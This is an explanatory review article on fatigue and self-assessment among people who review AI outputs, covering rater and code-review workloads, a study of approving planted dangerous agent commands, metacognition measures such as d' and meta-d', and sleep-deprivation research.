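# Fatigue and miscalibrated self-assessment among people who review AI outputs

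## What reviewers of AI outputs do, and how fatigue enters

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) usually have a person, the reviewer, judge whether its outputs or proposed actions are acceptable. Some reviewers rate chatbot answers for the company that builds the chatbot. Others read code that a model wrote, check a machine's reading of a scan, or allow or refuse the steps of an AI agent, a program that works through a task by running commands and opening files. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

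The quality of the check depends on the reviewer's attention when she reaches a verdict. Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform, caused by sleep loss, the time of day or long work, and relieved by rest. A tired reviewer may miss errors. She may also lose track of how many she is missing, which is a separate failure of self-assessment, a person's judgement of how well they are performing or have performed. A reviewer who doesn't realise she is missing more errors has no reason to slow down, ask for help or go home.

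### The kinds of review

Chatbot developers pay people to score or rank answers, and commonly train the model towards the answers that raters preferred, so a rater's lapse can pass into the product. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* describes thousands of people in the United States whom the contractor GlobalLogic hired to work on the output of Google's AI, at $16 to $21 an hour. One of them imagined someone newly diagnosed with bladder cancer sitting in a car and looking up the text she was editing. Another found after six months that the timer on each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, according to the Guardian reporting reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of about 500 words, sometimes more. Google disputes that these ratings directly affect its systems, and told the Guardian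 that they help to measure them.

In code review, a practice older than AI, a programmer who wants to change shared software submits a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes, and a colleague reads it before it goes in. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. One interviewee described a pull request in which AI had fixed the reported problem but, in doing so, introduced a fault in how people would view their mail nearly all the time. The team realised this only after the code had gone in.

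Approving an agent's actions is a different task from reading its code, because a command can delete data or expose a password and leave no trace in the finished program. Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, reports a test of such approvals in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew that the study was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

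In the last kind of review, a person confirms or overrules a machine's judgement. A radiologist may open a scan on which software has marked a suspicious area, and a teacher may receive an essay with a proposed grade. Banks have begun to work this way too. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them.

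The share of outputs with a problem to catch varies a good deal between these jobs. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and since most of the commands are probably safe, somebody who approved everything would be right nearly every time. Code reviewers have more to find. Of those Newman and colleagues asked, 31% said that at least half the time they found problems the author should have caught. The jobs also differ in what sets the pace, which is a timer for raters, a queue of waiting colleagues for code reviewers, and the agent's speed for people who approve its commands.

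### One reviewer's day

Suppose an engineer who reviews code for a mail program has gone to bed at one and got up at six all week. This is sleep restriction, which means too little sleep on several nights in a row. On Thursday she opens her first pull request at nine and is still reading at half past eleven, without a break. Her time on task, the length of time she has worked at the same task without stopping, is now two and a half hours. When errors are rare, detection tends to fall as time on task grows, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

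In the evening she is on call. A server fails at midnight, and at four in the morning she is approving an agent's repair commands. This is close to the body clock's night-time low, when alertness drops even in people who slept well the day before. If she works through to Friday without sleeping, she has reached total sleep deprivation, defined as at least one night without sleep.

All of these cause fatigue, and by Friday morning they are all affecting her at once. They should still be named separately because they have different remedies. Twenty minutes away from the screen may relieve the fatigue of two and a half hours of reading, but it will not make up for a week of short nights, and a week of good sleep will not prevent the drop in alertness at four in the morning.

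Some other conditions are easy to confuse with fatigue. Sleepiness is the tendency to fall asleep, and the engineer may well have felt little of it at half past eleven, even though she was already reading less well than at nine. Boredom can start in the first ten minutes of a shift, without any exhaustion. Hall is referring to boredom when he tells American Banker that people who check a system every day and find nothing wrong will "tune out". Burnout develops more slowly. Researchers interviewed by Axios for *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describe it as chronic workplace stress that leads to exhaustion, negative feelings about work and reduced effectiveness. One free weekend is unlikely to cure it. Reviewers can also miss errors for reasons unrelated to tiredness. The engineer may have seen so many similar prompts that she no longer reads them (habituation),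 or she may follow the machine's recommendation without checking it enough (automation bias).

Three times in this day she has to act on her own estimate of how reliable she is. At 11:30 a.m. she finishes reviewing a pull request without finding a defect, and must either trust that result or read the code again. After lunch she gets a change to encryption code that she half understands, and she can decide on it herself or pass it to a colleague. At 4 a.m. she can keep approving commands or wake the next person on the list.

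Workplaces vary widely in how much they allow these decisions. For a time, raters of Google's Gemini model had a written instruction to skip any prompt for which they lacked "critical expertise", as Android Authority reported. Under that instruction, a rater could skip an item because she knew no chemistry, but hardly because she had been rating answers for seven hours. The decisions also require different knowledge. To reread or pass on the right items, the engineer has to know which of her verdicts are shaky. To stop at the right hour, she needs only a rough sense of how well she is doing overall, and she could have that sense without being able to pick out her shaky verdicts, or the reverse.

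### What is known about workload and tiredness

*'Like drinking from a firehose'*, an opinion article by Mary Tate and Haibo Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, draws on an industry panel and talks with organisations to discuss people who check AI output. Tate and Yang write that the author of a report or prototype once did about 80% of the work and the reviewer polished the rest, but the author now does less than 20%. Someone with a text generator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they cannot keep up. Experts burn out and resign, and more junior colleagues who trust AI more readily may replace them. The percentages are the speakers' impressions and nobody timed the work, but the mechanism is credible because AI speeds up drafting much more than reading.

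Code reviewers give a similar account in larger numbers. In the study by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said that keeping up with the volume of review had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Of the 322 who answered the questions on strain, 56% felt more mentally drained by code review than before AI-assisted authoring, while 24% disagreed; 53% had less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed. About a third said that they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. Pressure to go faster had grown for 42% and eased for 13%. The study covered one company, and 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, so developers with a grievance about review may be overrepresented.

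Outside software, the best-known figures come from a 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. They asked whether respondents had ever experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. Axios reports that 14% of those who used AI said yes. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that work requiring a high degree of oversight was associated with 12% greater mental fatigue, 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload.

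The question covers a respondent's whole working life with AI, so a single bad afternoon is enough for a yes. It also doesn't separate people who write with AI from people who check its output. Finally, respondents have to judge the cause of their own tiredness, and somebody who slept five hours and then supervised three agents has no good way to tell which of the two wore them out.

The Wellington accounts, the BCG survey and the developers' answers are all self-reports. They record how people feel and what they believe about their work, but they don't measure whether their verdicts were right.

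Not all the self-reports point to a heavier load. In *Beyond Productivity* (2026), Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional developers over time and found that they generally thought AI assistants were good for their cognitive load. BCG's wider survey of 11,749 white-collar employees in 14 countries found that AI improved people's experience of work but also made the work more mentally demanding (Malinga, *AI reshapes jobs while increasing mental demands*, 2026). In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half reported both.

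This need not be a contradiction. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) distinguishes the burden of assuring the quality of AI output from the mental effort of processing it, and attributes part of that effort to the number of small decisions each task now contains. A developer can finish earlier and still have made far more decisions along the way. The surveys cannot show whether that leaves her more tired at the end of the day than a day of typing would have.

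There is also some reason to doubt that people can report their load accurately. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read short Java programs, some with an AI assistant and some without. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm buzzed and the student pressed a button; slower presses indicate that the main task requires more mental effort. With the assistant, reactions were 11.2% slower, but the students' ratings of their workload did not change. Reactions were still about 7% slower in the quiz that followed, when the assistant was no longer available. The students were novices getting help from an AI, not reviewers judging its output, and the experiment measured load in the moment, not fatigue. Still, the reaction times showed an added load that did not appear in the students' ratings, and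 in such a case a survey would understate the strain.

The evidence is thinnest for people who rate answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines how a rater's condition might affect the preferences used in training, reports that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited and that most existing evidence comes from content moderation and safety labelling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a small study, shows what fatigue might look like in labelling records. Three people labelled texts by sentiment in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh, and agreement among the labellers fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. The trend was clear in two of the three people and could reflect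 either fatigue or a habit that had set in.

### The argument for outside limits

If reviewers are tired, it seems natural to let them manage it, since they know best how they feel. The case against doing so has four steps:

1. Fatigue makes reviewers' verdicts worse.
2. Tired reviewers do not notice enough of the decline.
3. So an organisation cannot rely on them to slow down or stop.
4. Limits and measurements imposed from outside do better.

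Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) come closest to this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns skills that fade through long reliance on automation. That is not fatigue in the sense used here, since a night's sleep would not restore those skills. Their remedies include rotation policies and training in recognising the signs of fatigue. If step 2 is true, the training is less dependable than rotation, because it helps only overseers who can notice the signs, while rotation works whether or not they do.

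Step 1 looks like the safe one, though there is less direct evidence from AI review than one might expect. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. These data come from the seller, which published them in support of an automatic replacement for the prompts. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The experiment didn't test whether the late group's vigilance returned after a rest, so habituation would explain the result just as well as fatigue.

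The word "enough" is important in step 2, because the step depends on whether tired people underestimate their impairment by enough to change what they do. Suppose a second reading takes the engineer ten minutes and always finds any defect, while a defect she lets through takes a hundred minutes to repair. Then she should read again whenever the chance that she has missed something exceeds 10%. Say the chance is 4% when she is rested and 15% when she is tired. If she estimates it at 12% when tired, she has underestimated her impairment but still correctly reads the code again. If she estimates it at 8%, she has noticed that her risk has doubled but approves the code without the second reading it needs. Evidence that tired people know they are tired therefore doesn't refute step 2, and evidence that they underestimate their impairment doesn't by itself establish it.

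Step 3 can also be true when step 2 is false. The developers who told Newman and colleagues that their reviews were less thorough than they wished had evidently noticed the problem, but the code still went through. A rater with a 15-minute timer may know that she is skimming. In such cases, pressure rather than a lack of insight might justify an outside limit, but a smaller queue or a real right to stop could work just as well.

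Step 4 compares a limit with self-assessment, and the first three steps do not establish which is better. A six-hour limit stops some people who are still reading well and does nothing about a colleague who arrived after four hours' sleep. To beat self-assessment, a limit has to lead to fewer such mistakes than the reviewers' own judgment would, with drawbacks that the organisation will accept.

The surveys provide almost no evidence about step 2, because they can count only the people who noticed their fatigue. One finance director in the BCG study described going back and forth with AI until it was impossible to tell whether the result made sense, then leaving it until the next day. This person was tired but still detected the problem and stopped, contrary to what step 2 would predict. Some respondents reported making more small mistakes in this state, so they had caught at least those.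 But a worker whose judgement had slipped without their feeling any different would have answered no, and would have been counted in the other 86% with people who were never tired. Separating these two groups requires measuring people's performance and their opinion of it at the same time, once when they are rested and once when they are tired.

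## How self-assessment is measured

Researchers give a reviewer items whose correct verdicts they already know, then compare her verdicts with her own assessment of them. They may ask her to rate her confidence after every item, estimate her overall performance at the end, or press a button whenever she notices she has made a mistake. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the claim that tired people "know they are impaired" is vague unless we know what the researchers asked them to do.

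### Confidence in single verdicts

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are correct. The simplest measure is mean confidence minus the share correct, which is ideally zero. Suppose the engineer attaches a probability to every verdict. If her confidence averages 90% and 80% of her verdicts are correct, she is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Overconfidence on some items can cancel underconfidence on others, so a stricter measure groups the verdicts by stated confidence and compares confidence with the share correct in each group.

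Resolution is how well a reviewer's confidence separates her correct verdicts from her wrong ones. If she says "80%" every time and is right 80% of the time, her calibration is perfect but her resolution is zero, and her ratings can't help her choose which outputs to review again. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives an example of perfect resolution with poor calibration. Someone answers 60% of questions correctly and reports 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every wrong one. Her confidence averages 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points. Yet if she rechecked only the answers she had rated at 80%, she would find all her mistakes without rechecking any correct answers.

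Researchers sometimes combine the two qualities in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. The score breaks down into

Brier score = O + C − R,

where O depends only on the share correct, C is the calibration error and R is the resolution. For the overconfident person this comes to 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262. Somebody who also gets 60% right but says "60%" every time scores 0.24 + 0 − 0 = 0.24. That is slightly better, although her ratings would not help anyone find a single error. An employer who wants to know which verdicts to recheck should therefore look at resolution separately.

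### Judging a whole session and noticing a mistake

A global judgement is a reviewer's single estimate of her performance over a whole task, such as "I caught about nine in ten errors today". If she is just repeating last month's audit score, the estimate may be accurate even though she has no idea which of her verdicts were wrong. It can also be wrong when her confidence in individual verdicts is well calibrated.

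In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019) had 29 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots. Each block mixed two tasks, each easy or hard, and with or without feedback. At the end of the block, people chose the task they thought they had done better on, and their bonus depended on their score on that task. Feedback made no difference to accuracy, which was about 85% on easy tasks and 67% on hard ones. But people chose the tasks without feedback less often and rated their performance on them lower. They tended to prefer a hard task with feedback to an easy one without it. A reviewer who seldom hears whether her verdicts were right may therefore underrate herself even when she isn't tired.

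Rouault and colleagues found that people's confidence in single items influenced their overall estimates of their performance, beyond what their accuracy and speed explained. Even so, in *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* (2024), which covered about 3,400 people, overall self-ratings had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.03), whereas item-by-item confidence did correlate with accuracy. A single rating is also hard to interpret because, as Fleming and Lau point out, someone who rates herself too highly may not notice her errors or may just dislike giving herself a low mark.

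Error awareness means consciously noticing that one has just made a mistake. For example, an engineer approves a command and immediately realises that it will delete the wrong folder. This differs from low confidence, because she may have been quite sure a second earlier. It also differs from calibration, which is how well her confidence matches her accuracy. If 30% of the verdicts she holds with 70% confidence are wrong, she is well calibrated on those verdicts, even if she never finds out which ones are wrong. A person who notices every slip of the finger can still be badly overconfident about faults she doesn't understand.

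Laboratory tests of error awareness use fast, simple tasks. In the one described in *Assessing Error Awareness as a Mediator of the Relationship between Subjective Concerns*, colour words appear on a screen, and people press a key when the word and its colour differ but hold back when they match. If they notice that they pressed wrongly, they press a second key. The score compares the errors they reported with those they didn't. The second key may distort the result. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* notes that people may not bother to press it, especially when items come quickly. But *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021), a review of 28 studies, suggests that knowing they must report errors may make people watch themselves more closely.

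None of those 28 studies had people report their errors as they made them. Most of the research on error monitoring relied on electrical brain responses, and some of it on whether people corrected themselves. Boardman and colleagues count correction as evidence of awareness, reasoning that a person must recognise an error before correcting it. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* gives reason to doubt this. Fourteen people had to look away from a target, and they noticed only about half of their errors. Their eyes then moved to the correct place after 93% of the errors they missed and 64% of those they noticed. Correction is therefore weak evidence of awareness in very fast tasks, although an engineer who reopens a pull request to change her verdict has almost certainly noticed something.

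### Seeing fewer faults or approving more readily

When a reviewer starts to approve more faulty outputs, she may have become worse at telling them from sound ones, or more willing to approve any output. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure these two changes in performance separately.

In this theory, each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions vary, partly because of random noise in her nervous system. Faulty outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some seem less suspicious than some sound ones. She rejects any output that seems more suspicious than some cut-off. She can therefore miss a fault without guessing carelessly, because the output may have looked fine to her.

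Two proportions describe her verdicts. The hit rate H is the share of faulty outputs that she rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that she rejects. Her sensitivity is

d' = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28. If the impressions from both kinds of output follow normal curves of equal width, d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves.

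A rested reviewer with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10 has a d' of about 2.12. Suppose that late in the day H falls to 0.65. If F stays at 0.10, d' falls to about 1.67, and she has become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. If F also falls, to about 0.04, d' is still about 2.12. She can distinguish them as well as before, but she has moved her cut-off and rejects fewer outputs of both kinds. In both cases she misses 35 of every 100 faulty outputs, up from 20, so an observer can tell the cases apart only by checking how often she rejects sound outputs. Fatigue might cause either change, since a tired reviewer may approve more outputs just to finish the queue.

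This matters for the Anthropic experiment, in which H fell because testers refused dangerous commands less often late in a session than early on. Determining whether they had become less able to recognise danger also requires knowing how often they refused safe commands at the same points. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing people on only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake".

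The overall share of correct verdicts is not a safe substitute for d'. In an example of Wixted's, one person recognises 84% of the faces she has seen before and mistakes 16% of the new faces for old ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes 50% of the new ones. With equal numbers of old and new faces, they score 84% and 74%. Both have a d' of about 2, which means they can tell old faces from new about equally well, and the second person scores lower because she says "yes" more readily.

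Testing with only a few faulty items causes a further problem, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. If a reviewer catches all 25 faulty items in a test, a standard correction counts 24.5 as caught, or 98%. If she catches all five in a smaller test, the same correction gives 90%, which lowers her d' by about 0.77 compared with the 25-item test.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes this framework for people who oversee AI. It points out that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can measure how well someone detects unfair outputs. The same problem arises when competent raters disagree about a chatbot's answers. Without an agreed verdict, researchers cannot calculate H, F or the share of correct judgments to compare with a reviewer's confidence.

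### Two hundred verdicts

An invented example shows why resolution matters in practice. Ana is rested, while Ben and Cleo are tired. Each gives 200 verdicts and marks some "unsure". A colleague then checks the marked verdicts and corrects any errors. All three reviewers mark 10% of their correct verdicts.

| | Ana: rested | Ben: tired, resolution intact | Cleo: tired, resolution damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
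| Wrong verdicts | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong and marked unsure | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Wrong and not marked | 8 | 16 | 26 |
| Correct but marked unsure | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| All items marked | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Ben makes twice as many errors as Ana, but both mark 60% of their errors, so 16 of Ben's get through and 8 of Ana's. Cleo makes as many errors as Ben but marks only 35% of them, so 26 get through. Ana and Cleo each mark 30 items in total, so a manager who counted only the marks would see no difference between them and might worry most about Ben.

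Ben's calibration has worsened even though his resolution has not. Ana is right about 95% of the time when she is sure and 60% of the time when she is unsure. If Ben means the same by these words, his confidence averages 88%, but only 80% of his verdicts are correct. He partly accounts for his decline by marking more items as unsure than Ana does, but twice as many of his errors as hers still reach the product.

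### Whether insight itself has declined

A tired reviewer's confidence can become less informative even if her insight is intact, because her judgments may rest on weaker evidence. In the extreme case, a person who answers purely by chance cannot tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones, however good her insight. To find out whether insight has declined, researchers have to test whether her confidence is less informative than expected given her current sensitivity.

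Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d' for this purpose in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (2012). In *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (2014), they describe the confidence rating as a second detection task, in which a person tries to tell her own correct verdicts from her wrong ones. The calculation starts with how often she is sure when right and how often she is sure when wrong, which for Ana are 90% and 40%. Meta-d' is the d' at which an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the verdicts, would produce the same two figures.

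The ratio of meta-d' to the person's real d' measures how efficiently her confidence uses the evidence. An ideal observer has a ratio of 1. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the verdict and the confidence rating.

Suppose that half of the 200 outputs are faulty and that each reviewer does equally well on faulty and sound ones. Then d' is 2.56 for Ana and 1.68 for Ben and Cleo, while meta-d' is about 2.77 for Ana and Ben and 1.81 for Cleo. The ratio of meta-d' to d' is therefore about 1.08 for Ana and Cleo and 1.65 for Ben. Cleo's marks have become less informative by about as much as the weaker evidence would predict, with no sign of any further loss of insight. Ben's ratio is surprising because, to go on marking 60% of his errors while making twice as many, he would probably need information that his verdicts did not use, perhaps from glancing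 at each item again after deciding.

This makes little difference to Cleo's employer, since 26 errors get through either way. Resolution is the more useful figure for judging whether tired people can compensate for their own decline. The ratio measures only whether fatigue harms self-knowledge beyond the harm it does to the verdicts. A study using the ratio could truthfully report that tired people's insight was intact even though their confidence had become a much poorer guide to their errors.

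The ratio also has practical limits. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from simple two-choice visual tasks. Meta-d' rose steeply when the task was easier, and dividing by d' removed most of that effect. But the ratio became unstable when d' was low, and Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person. Even with 400 trials, the ratio's test-retest reliability across days was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a drop in one engineer's ratio between Monday and Friday would be weak evidence that the engineer's self-assessment had worsened. Mixing easy and hard items also inflates the ratio, and a real review queue contains both typing errors and subtle security holes. Rahnev also cautions against assuming that a ratio above 1 reflects extra information, so the explanation offered for Ben would need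 checking.

### Sleepiness ratings and simple correlations

Some researchers have compared people's ratings of their own sleepiness with their test scores and treated the result as a measure of self-assessment. Boardman and colleagues excluded such studies from their review because feeling sleepy is different from believing that one is performing badly. At four in the morning, the engineer might rate her sleepiness at eight out of ten and still think her approvals are sound. There is also no way to tell whether eight out of ten is too high or too low for someone who misses 35% of faults. A sleepiness rating therefore cannot show whether she over- or underestimates her performance.

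Asking reviewers directly about their performance is better, but their answers may still come from expectation. A reviewer who knows she hasn't slept may rate herself low because she believes people do badly without sleep. She would then give the same low rating even if her reviewing was as good as usual.

Another common method is to correlate confidence with accuracy across items and treat a weaker correlation as a sign of poorer insight. But the correlation also depends on how readily a person gives high or low ratings. Suppose two reviewers each get 80% of their verdicts right and their confidence reflects the evidence perfectly, again with half the outputs faulty. One is reluctant to admit doubt and marks only 6 of 200 verdicts unsure, while the other marks 100. The correlation is about 0.13 for the reluctant reviewer and 0.31 for the other, although their insight is identical.

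Sleep loss could easily change people's rating habits, for instance by making them more cautious about claiming to be sure. Boardman and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed had controlled for rating habits or level of performance. If the correlation weakens after a night without sleep, people may have lost insight, but they may also have changed how they use the scale or become worse at the task.

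## Whether people short of sleep know how impaired they are

The claim that people short of sleep don't know how impaired they are usually goes back to an experiment that Van Dongen and colleagues published in 2003. Forty-eight healthy adults lived in a laboratory. For 14 nights, some spent eight hours a night in bed, some six and some four. Others went three nights without sleep. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a summary of the experiment, 35 of the 48 were in the two-week groups, which leaves 13 who went without sleep. Participants rated their sleepiness and took tests of memory and attention. The attention test was the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people press a button as soon as a signal appears. It is sensitive to sleep loss, and researchers usually count a response slower than half a second as a lapse.

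People who spent six or four hours in bed each night got steadily worse on every test over the two weeks, and the four-hour group declined more. By the end, according to Soon, the six-hour group had as many lapses as people who had missed a whole night's sleep. The eight-hour group showed no reliable decline. Sleepiness ratings rose sharply when the short nights began but only slightly after that, and they did not reliably distinguish the four-hour group from the six-hour group.

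Van Dongen and colleagues could predict the lapses in all four groups from the total hours people had spent awake beyond 15.84 a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18, an excess of 2.16 hours a day, or about 30 hours in a fortnight. Someone who stays up all night and goes to bed after 40 hours awake has an excess of about 24 hours. By this measure, the engineer who sleeps from one until six every night would also reach 24 excess hours on the eighth day.

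Van Dongen and colleagues inferred from the flat sleepiness curve that participants were largely unaware of their growing deficits. But they had asked participants how sleepy they felt, not how well they were performing. Participants may also have been comparing themselves with the past few days. If so, a steady rating after a week of four-hour nights meant only that they felt about as sleepy as they had on those days.

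The comparison between the four-hour and six-hour groups is more useful evidence. Both groups reported feeling about equally sleepy, although one was clearly more impaired than the other. If an employer told reviewers to stop when their sleepiness reached eight out of ten, the rule would treat the two groups alike.

### Sleepiness as a warning

Felt sleepiness is a better guide to impairment over a single long stretch awake. In *Awareness of sleepiness*, people's sleepiness ratings began to rise three hours before their performance fell, and each person's ratings correlated closely with their own lapses over that time (r = 0.75). People also feel sleepier and have worse attention after one short night. The meta-analysis *Impact of one night of sleep restriction* found that lapses increased by about half a standard deviation, with no significant effect on working memory or the ability to hold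 back a response.

Comparisons between people are less reliable. In *Awareness of sleepiness*, the correlation between people was weaker than the correlation within each person, although it grew with time awake. In *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness in sleep deprivation*, Leproult and colleagues (2003) found that people differ consistently both in how alert they feel without sleep and in how alert they are, but that the two differences are unrelated. A manager who assigns the night's approvals to the engineer who feels most alert may therefore do no better than choosing at random.

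The body clock also affects how well people short of sleep judge their own alertness. Zhou, Ferguson and colleagues (2012), in *Mismatch between subjective alertness and objective performance under sleep restriction*, kept 27 young men on a 28-hour day so that their waking hours fell at every phase of the clock. Thirteen had the equivalent of eight hours in bed per 24, and the rest had less. Among the men short of sleep, the gap between how alert they felt and how well they performed was greatest during the biological night, the hours when the body is set for sleep. An engineer who approves commands at four in the morning after a week of short nights is working under those conditions.

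### Judging a whole test

In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 182 healthy adults to a night awake in the laboratory or a normal night at home. In the morning, at midday and in the afternoon of the next day, everyone took five short tests on a phone: reacting to a letter, adding two-digit numbers, remembering the order in which squares had flashed, recognising words from a list and naming the colour of a printed word. After each test they answered "How did you perform on the test?" on a scale from 1 to 9.

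The people who had stayed awake rated themselves lower than the rested group did, with 51% of their ratings at or above the median for the whole study, compared with 68% in the rested group. They also did somewhat worse on most of the tests, so as a group they were right to rate themselves lower. This contradicts the simplest form of the claim, that people without sleep think they are performing as well as ever.

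People can know that sleep loss impairs performance without knowing how badly they have just done themselves. Sundelin and colleagues could not measure calibration, because a rating of 7 might mean 80% correct to one person and 95% to another. They instead checked whether people who scored below the median also rated themselves below it, and whether the rest rated themselves at or above it. Sleep-deprived participants placed themselves on the correct side 55% of the time and rested participants 59%, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

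Sundelin and colleagues' result is weak evidence that insight survives a night without sleep, because their test could hardly have detected even a complete loss of it. They had decided that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they put the probability of a difference that large below 1%. But the rested group showed very little insight. If the sleep-deprived group had been guessing, they would have scored about 50%, which is nine points below the rested group and still inside the ten-point limit.

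Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The rested group scored about 8.6 points above that and the sleep-deprived group about 5.2 points above it, so the sleep-deprived group's margin over guessing was about two-fifths smaller. The true difference between the groups is very uncertain. It probably lies between zero and seven points, and seven points would be most of the rested group's margin. Sundelin and colleagues warn that near-chance accuracy in both groups may have hidden an effect.

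The separate tests give some support to that warning. For each test, the table shows the range that probably contains the true share of correct placements.

| Test | Rested | Sleep-deprived |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising words | 63–73% | 57–67% |
| Order of flashing squares | 62–73% | 54–64% |
| Adding numbers | 51–62% | 52–63% |
| Naming colours | 46–57% | 45–56% |
| Reacting to a letter | 44–55% | 41–52% |

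Rested people could place themselves reasonably well on the two memory tests, and sleep-deprived people were worse at this by roughly six and eight points. On the other three tests, rested people were close to guessing where they stood, and a sleepless night made little difference. Sleep loss would produce this pattern if it harmed insight but most of the tests could not detect the harm. The evidence is weak because the test-by-test analysis was exploratory and the range for the difference on word recognition includes zero.

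The lower ratings may also reflect expectation, since everyone in the sleepless group knew they had been up all night. Sundelin and colleagues cite a study of night-shift nurses who were pessimistic about their reaction times even though these had slowed only a little. If expectation produces the low ratings, they will be roughly right for people whom sleep loss affects about as much as usual, too harsh for those who cope well and too generous for those who cope badly.

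Expectation could also explain why people in one study rated their performance lower after short nights at home. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* (Saksvik-Lehouillier, Saksvik and colleagues, 2020), 52 young adults slept normally for a week and then about two hours less than usual for three nights. They took a 14-minute test in which they had to press a button for every letter except X. After the short nights they pressed faster but also pressed for X more often. Their average rating of their own performance fell from 5.0 out of ten before the short nights to 4.1 after the first and 4.0 after the third.

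The participants did worse and reported doing worse. But tedium may also have lowered their ratings. They all took the test five times in the same sequence, with no comparison group that kept sleeping normally, and their positive mood had been declining since the first week, before anyone lost sleep. They also described their sleep on the short nights as deeper than usual (4.1 on a five-point scale, up from 3.5). An engineer who goes by how soundly she slept could therefore feel reassured after a night that was two hours too short.

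### Too harsh or too generous

Researchers can tell whether people over- or underestimate their decline only if the estimates are in the same units as the scores. In *The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation*, Boardman, Bei and colleagues (2018) had 40 adults estimate their speed on the psychomotor vigilance task and their accuracy in mental arithmetic over 60 hours awake. During that time, participants judged their reaction times accurately but underestimated their accuracy in arithmetic, especially on harder sums.

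After two recovery nights of eight hours each, participants overestimated how much their reaction times had improved. Similarly, a code reviewer might judge her reaction speed correctly, or even underestimate it, during a weekend emergency, but on Monday she feels restored and may be slower than she thinks.

Other experiments give conflicting answers. The 2021 review by Boardman and colleagues covers 28 studies, of which 20 used total sleep deprivation and eight used sleep restriction. In several, sleep loss made no difference to how accurately people estimated their performance. In seven studies it did make a difference, on a total of 14 tasks. People became more cautious on nine of those tasks and overestimated themselves more on the other five. Boardman and colleagues conclude that sleep loss typically makes estimates more conservative, but nine out of 14 is a thin majority. If both directions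 were equally likely on each task, nine or more of the 14 tasks would show more caution about one time in five.

Boardman and colleagues included 11 of the 28 studies in their meta-analyses, seven of them in the one on estimates of performance. In those seven, people underestimated their performance overall (p < 0.00001), but less when sleep-deprived than when rested (p = 0.07). Results varied widely, and about four-fifths of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance (I² = 82%). The decrease in underestimation was clear only on tests of attention.

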